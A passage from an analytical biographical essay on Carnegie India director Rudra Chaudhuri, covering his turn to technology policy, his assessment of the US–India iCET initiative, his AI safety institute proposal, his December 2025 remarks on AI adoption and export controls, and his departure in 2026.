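A host like the foreign ministry helps a think tank attract ministers and foreign officials, whose presence gives companies a reason to pay for a place near them. In 2025 Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Qualcomm were among the summit's eleven corporate partners, and the philanthropy Tata Trusts also supported it. The ministry gets a conference where officials can test ideas without making a formal commitment. In 2022 the ministry devoted most of the first day to preparing for India's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

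A director who needs the foreign minister to come back next year has a reason not to press him too hard on stage. This is a risk to the independence that Burns had named as part of Carnegie's purpose when he appointed Chaudhuri, even though Carnegie India takes no institutional positions and its scholars write under their own names. Carnegie India's summary of the 2025 interview covers India's opportunities, trade talks, nuclear energy and success with digital services, and includes no challenge to the government's policies.

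The recommendations from the 2025 sessions were also comfortable for the hosts. Participants wanted Washington to loosen its limits on AI chip exports to India, which would have suited the Indian government and probably several of the sponsors. They did ask India to change its nuclear liability law, but Jaishankar had accepted the need for that in his interview.

The foreign ministry's involvement evidently did not keep criticism of governments off the programme of the 2021 summit, although general criticism is easier to allow than criticism of the host. Polcumpally (2022) reports in *India's Race of Technology and Digitisation* that Michael Nelson, of the Carnegie Endowment, spoke bluntly about how governments use data, listing surveillance, rent-seeking and the wish to control data companies among the forces behind data laws. The summit also included Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime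 minister, and data specialists from Amazon and Google.

Polcumpally, a doctoral researcher in India who had attended most of the summits, thought the panels had reached no significant conclusion about how countries should regulate data together. He also argued that governments should not make such policy in closed rooms, and that civil society and universities should discuss the results. Off-the-record meetings let officials speak more freely, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a recommendation came from a scholar, a ministry or a company that paid for the event.

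Carnegie India had connections with the technology industry before Chaudhuri became director. Shivnath Thukral, its first managing director, was Facebook's head of public policy for India and South Asia by December 2017, when he chaired a session at the summit. Two years later he spoke on Chaudhuri's panel about data flows, a subject in which Facebook had a commercial interest.

### Why he changed field

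Chaudhuri does not appear to have explained the change in a published interview, so the case for any explanation rests mainly on dates.

The best-supported explanation for his turn to technology policy is the centre's existing remit. Its founding programme included technology, and by the time he took over, the summit was an annual event with ministry backing. He had to open the next one five months after his appointment, and any director would have needed to learn the subject. The summit continued after he left, under Anit Mukherjee, a scholar of civil–military relations who had taught at the King's India Institute. Carnegie India now lists technology first among its three programmes, though it has again chosen a director from security studies.

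The growing role of technology in relations between India and the United States explains his own move less well. *Why India needs a techno-strategic doctrine*, published in India's World, compares the two countries' joint statements of 2009 and 2010 with a fact sheet from September 2024. The early statements barely mention high technology, while the fact sheet begins with subjects such as semiconductors and critical minerals. The change is real, but the comparison cannot show when it happened because it spans fourteen years.

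The timing also gives this explanation little support. The 2017 summit gave its opening sessions to Japan, not the United States. Chaudhuri's biography mentioned technology diplomacy in November 2021, six months before the Indian and American governments announced iCET, their framework for cooperation on critical and emerging technology. American interest probably made the subject more important to the centre and brought more officials to its meetings, but it is less likely to have started Chaudhuri's own interest.

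The turn to technology was still partly Chaudhuri's own choice. He chaired technical sessions and co-wrote an academic article on data, although running a technology programme did not require him to research the subject himself. He could have opened the summit each year, gone on writing about the Emergency, and left technology to his colleagues. Rajesh Bansal, a senior adviser, chaired the discussion of 5G in 2019, and other fellows worked on finance and regulation.

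Chaudhuri most likely took up technology because of his remit as director, and went so far into it by choice. Technology did not appear in his biography until he had been director for at least a year, so he probably did not take the job in order to leave history behind.

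## Work on US–India technology ties and AI, and his departure in 2026

Chaudhuri's main study of technology policy is about iCET, the US–India technology framework. His *How Washington and New Delhi Can Further Tech Ties* dates the framework's launch to 24 May 2022, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Joe Biden met in Tokyo. In October 2024, he and Konark Bhandari, a fellow at Carnegie India, published a long assessment, *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*. They judged that iCET was delivering results, but found far more progress on semiconductors, space and defence than on AI.

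### How iCET worked

The two national security advisers, Ajit Doval and Jake Sullivan, ran iCET through their own staffs, with support from the foreign ministries. They held formal meetings in Washington in January 2023 and in New Delhi in June 2024, and the governments published factsheets of their plans. Senior backing helped officials push decisions through departments that would otherwise have been slow or reluctant, but it also made iCET dependent on a few people who might leave after the next election.

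Chaudhuri (2023), in *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?*, had already described iCET as a set of parallel talks that should not be expected to produce a single deal. The governments could add subjects as they went along. Defence was not a central topic at the first large roundtable, held during the Global Technology Summit in December 2022, but it was central to the agenda a month later.

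India's main aim was relief from American export controls. Many Indian officials and business leaders wanted a blanket exemption from the rules on arms exports, but American agencies made clear in early 2023 that India had no chance of one. The United States was then preparing exceptions for Australia and Britain, its partners in the AUKUS submarine agreement. Some Americans mainly wanted to know whether India could help the United States beat China in technology.

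### What it delivered

The authors compared the joint statement that Modi and Biden issued in June 2023, item by item, with the situation in October 2024.

| Area | Achieved | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Start of work on a $2.75 billion assembly and testing plant in Gujarat for the American chipmaker Micron | Use of a State Department chip fund, pending a second review of India's industry |
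| Space | India's signature of the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for space exploration | Launch of NISAR, a joint radar satellite with antenna problems |
| Export controls | A regular Strategic Trade Dialogue and faster licences for some firms | Any general exemption from the arms-export rules |
| Defence | India's agreement to buy 31 MQ-9B drones; INDUS-X, a network of start-ups, investors and defence officials | Joint production of General Electric jet engines; an investment fund for INDUS-X |
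| AI and biotechnology | Mostly meetings and workshops | Most of the practical cooperation |

The Micron plant is the most visible success, but it is hard to credit iCET for it. Micron was investing $825 million, and Indian central and state subsidies covered the rest. India had extended its chip subsidies to assembly and testing plants, and settled Micron's tax treatment in less than six months, whereas similar agreements can take six years. Micron also had a reason to look beyond China, where the internet regulator had declared its chips a security risk in May 2023. Chaudhuri and Bhandari concede that the investment was not a direct result of iCET. They still think the new mood between the governments produced the quick tax agreement, although their evidence is mostly the impressions of people involved.

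It is hard to tell how much iCET contributed to the two large defence deals, because both the drone purchase, which went back to at least 2016, and the jet engine proposal were older than the initiative. The authors argue that attention from the two security councils revived both. The drone sale did survive months of hard questions in Congress about an alleged Indian plot to kill someone on American soil. But the authors say they cannot judge what would have happened without iCET, so their checklist is good evidence that many promised things happened and much weaker evidence of why.

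Their findings on export controls are more useful, because they suggest that India had partly misread the problem. The US Commerce Department refused only about 1 per cent of licence applications, and the trend for India was similar. Less than 0.5 per cent of American exports to India needed a licence under the department's rules. Since 2018 India had also been allowed to import many controlled goods without a licence, but it used this exemption for only about $7.7 million of trade in 2022, while other countries used it for $1.3 billion.

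A low refusal rate leaves out firms that never apply, and Indian officials said the paperwork deterred many of them. Start-ups, unlike large companies, could not hire lawyers in Washington. American officials therefore responded sensibly by running workshops for Indian companies, and some entrepreneurs later got licences in three or four months instead of a year or more.

Chaudhuri was also assessing something he had taken part in. He and Bhandari had organised iCET meetings and worked with about a dozen Indian space companies, and they compare their method to an anthropologist's "participant observation". In his historical articles he had checked one government's files against another's, but here he relied on unnamed officials, many of whom had an interest in iCET's success, and on joint statements that he knew negotiators tended to pad. He and Bhandari acknowledge these limits, and their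 access let them record things the factsheets left out, such as talk of "iCET fatigue".

### Their advice, and the change of president

Most of the paper's recommendations are practical. It recommended that India set up a legal office to help small firms deal with American licences, and have professional managers run the INDUS-X fund. It called on Washington to drop licence requirements for some spacecraft parts and infrared cameras, and to approve more Indian companies for shipments under a general authorisation. General Electric's Indian business was the only one in India with this approval, compared with ten entities in China.

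They were less sure how to run iCET itself. One option was to give the foreign ministries a formal share in leading it, and another was to bring in several other ministries. The most radical was to treat iCET as a temporary project that had served its purpose. Involving more ministries would have improved its chances of outlasting its founders, but might have reduced the speed that the authors valued.

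They correctly expected a Trump administration to rebrand or redesign iCET because of its association with Biden. During Modi's visit to the United States in February 2025, the two governments announced TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group* describes TRUST as renewed energy for work begun under iCET.

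The authors were less accurate about the wider relationship. They wrote that India's purchases of Russian oil were "hardly a matter of disagreement", ten months before the United States imposed a penalty tariff over them. They thought Trump's tariffs were unlikely to do lasting harm to technology cooperation, and this narrower forecast has held up better. In February 2026 India signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration meant to counter China's dominance of critical minerals (Mishra 2026, *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*).

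### Digital infrastructure and AI safety

Chaudhuri's work on AI grew out of his interest in digital public infrastructure (DPI). *What is the DPI Approach?* (Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri, 2023) offered diplomats and negotiators language for defining the idea, which India promoted that year as president of the G20.

In February 2024, Chaudhuri and three co-authors published a second paper, *The Future of Digital Public Infrastructure* (Varma, Matthan and colleagues, 2024), on how small countries could adopt such systems. They note that building a custom national identity or payment system can take one to three years before a pilot starts. They propose ready-made packages that a country could install on a public or private cloud and test within three to six months. The packages would suit the more than 75 jurisdictions with under a million people, which often lack the engineers to build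 their own.

To limit the risk of dependence, the authors proposed that the core software be open-source, so that no supplier could lock a country in, and that each country control its own data and be able to move to a custom system later. Three of the four authors had helped build India's systems and were advising other governments, so they had a professional stake in the approach they recommended.

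Chaudhuri turned to AI safety that September. Britain and the United States had set up government institutes to test advanced AI systems, and India was considering one of its own. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024) reports that Indian opinion was divided. Supporters thought an institute could provide technical skills the government lacked and give poorer countries a voice in setting global norms. Sceptics, many of them in industry, feared it would become another regulator.

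He proposed that India set up a laboratory at a leading university or innovation hub instead of copying the existing models. Technologists from countries as different as Kenya and Germany could work there on farming, water or health, using cheap computing power and open-source language models adapted with Indian data. The ministries would continue to handle regulation.

This is an attractive plan for a research centre, but it leaves out most of what a safety institute does. Chaudhuri says his version would meet the safety needs set out at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, but he doesn't explain who would test a powerful model or what would happen if it failed. He gave the subject more attention a month later, when he and Bhandari called on countries to agree on how to assess risks and set thresholds. They had just held a workshop in Bengaluru with staff from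 the British, American and Singaporean institutes. They expected India to announce its own institute, perhaps by the end of 2024, and the government did so in January 2025.

### The remarks of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Carnegie India held its Innovation Dialogue in New Delhi as an official event ahead of India's AI Impact Summit. On the sidelines, Chaudhuri told the news agency ANI that discussion in countries like the United States and China often revolved around superintelligence, according to its report in The Tribune, *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). He said India cared more about what AI could do now for farmers, patients and students, and gave the example of 16 million Indian farmers who get AI advice on their crops in 19 or 20 languages.

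The phrase "fear-driven regulation" appears in the report's headline but not in Chaudhuri's quoted remarks. He said that regulation was "obviously important", and that the government did not want to regulate AI while the technology was still developing but would do so to some degree. He was mostly describing the government's policy, though clearly with approval.

He also said that India had more than ten semiconductor projects under way, and cited this as evidence against the early sceptics. It is evidence against those who doubted that India could attract the industry at all. In 2024 he and Bhandari had discussed other critics, who thought that a subsidy race with richer countries could be ruinous and would create few jobs, and had defended the subsidies mainly as a geopolitical bet. Because the subsidies helped to attract the projects, the number of projects does not settle whether those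 critics were right.

His other subject was the "diffusion rule", a regulation on the export of advanced AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were almost completely shut out. India was in the large middle group, which faced licensing requirements and caps on how much computing power each country could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

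Chaudhuri said India had been unhappy with its classification. This is understandable, since its 2018 trade status had put it level with NATO allies for many controlled goods. He was cautiously optimistic about the framework that the Trump administration was considering in its place. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had just announced large investments in India, and he argued that the country could not become a major location for data centres without pragmatic export controls.

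### Adoption and dependence

A country like India has a strong case for putting AI adoption first. Training the most advanced models is extremely expensive, while farmers and patients can benefit from models that others have built. Chaudhuri's farming example shows that AI services can reach very large numbers of farmers in their own languages, but not whether the advice improved their harvests.

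The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 adopted the same priorities. After Chaudhuri had left, Carnegie India's staff published a collection of essays on the summit. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul declaration, six in the Paris declaration and none in the New Delhi declaration, which refers to "secure and trusted AI" instead. By their count, 92 countries endorsed the New Delhi text, including the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. Carnegie India had advised one of the summit's working groups, so its staff were not neutral observers. The declaration was also voluntary, which made it easier for governments to sign.

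But adoption and safety are not really alternatives. A farmer who gets bad advice in a language the developer barely tested has a safety problem today, whatever happens with superintelligence. At the summit, thirteen AI companies promised to improve testing in underrepresented languages, which suggests that current testing falls short. If India cannot test the systems itself, it has to rely on foreign companies and governments to tell it whether the systems work.

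Access is the other weak point. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) report in *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* that on 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to restrict its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to American citizens. The company could not build nationality checks in that time, so it withdrew both models from the market. García-Herrero and Dutta think India is more exposed to such a cut-off than its recent progress suggests, and want it to help lead a coalition of countries in the same position.

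Chaudhuri had anticipated a version of this problem in October 2024, when he and Bhandari wrote that the US government was reportedly considering export controls on advanced AI models, aimed at China and Russia, and that Indian insiders were asking, "Could this happen to us?" They recommended an open channel for talks between the Indian and US governments. Talks are little use against an order with 90 minutes' notice, though they may help to shape a rule that takes months to write.

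Digital public infrastructure is not a reassuring precedent either. Varma and colleagues cite Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe as proof that an open payment system encourages competition, while Mishra cites them as proof that Western firms dominate a supposedly public system. Varma and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a non-profit Indian body runs the underlying network and other apps can use it. With a closed AI model, however, the foreign company owns the core technology as well as the app, and India has no equivalent public network.

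Commentators disagree about what India should do. Arun (2026), in *Beyond the Summit*, argues that real independence in AI depends on chips, factories and long-term capital, not on apps. The Pioneer's *The fable lesson* argues that India lacks both the computing power and the chip industry to build a competitive frontier model, and should instead use the size of its market as leverage. Bhandari, Chaudhuri's co-author, has moved closer to Arun. In *Build, Not Buy*, an article for Carnegie India, he argues that India should stop asking only what applications it can build on someone else's infrastructure.

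More data centres would solve only part of the problem. They would bring computing power within India's borders, but an American company operating there would still have to follow American export rules. They would also use more water, a drawback that Chaudhuri's reported remarks did not mention. Most of India's data centres are in cities already short of water, and Singh and colleagues report estimates that the industry's annual water use will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030.

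Indian farmers would gain nothing from waiting for an Indian frontier model, so adoption is still reasonable, but the cut-off makes the choice of technology more important. An advice service may not need the most powerful model, and a government cannot easily withdraw an open model that India has already downloaded. Chaudhuri's 2024 proposal to adapt open-source models with Indian data therefore addresses the problem better than anything in his reported remarks of December 2025.

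### His departure

On 3 February 2026, less than two weeks before the summit opened, the Carnegie Endowment announced that Anit Mukherjee would be the next director of Carnegie India. Mukherjee, a former Indian army officer, was to start in July, and Arun K. Singh, a former Indian ambassador to the United States and France, would take a leadership role until then. Singh is probably the Arun Singh whom Chaudhuri and Bhandari thank for reviewing their iCET paper.

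The Carnegie Endowment's *Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director* (2026) gives no reason for Chaudhuri's departure and mentions no new post. It refers to him in one sentence, as the centre's leader since 2018. His biographical page on the Endowment's website adds only that he is no longer with Carnegie India. The page still lists his visiting fellowship at King's and a seat on the Asia advisory board of La Trobe University in Australia, but neither would explain the move.

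The timing was awkward, because Carnegie India had spent months preparing for the summit and Chaudhuri had been its public face as recently as December. He may simply have wanted to leave after more than seven years, and the timing is not evidence of a dispute. The summit went ahead from 16 to 21 February. By late August Mukherjee was writing for the centre on his own subject. *A Halting Turn* (Mukherjee, 2026) argues that bureaucracies bound by habit can carry out only limited military reform.
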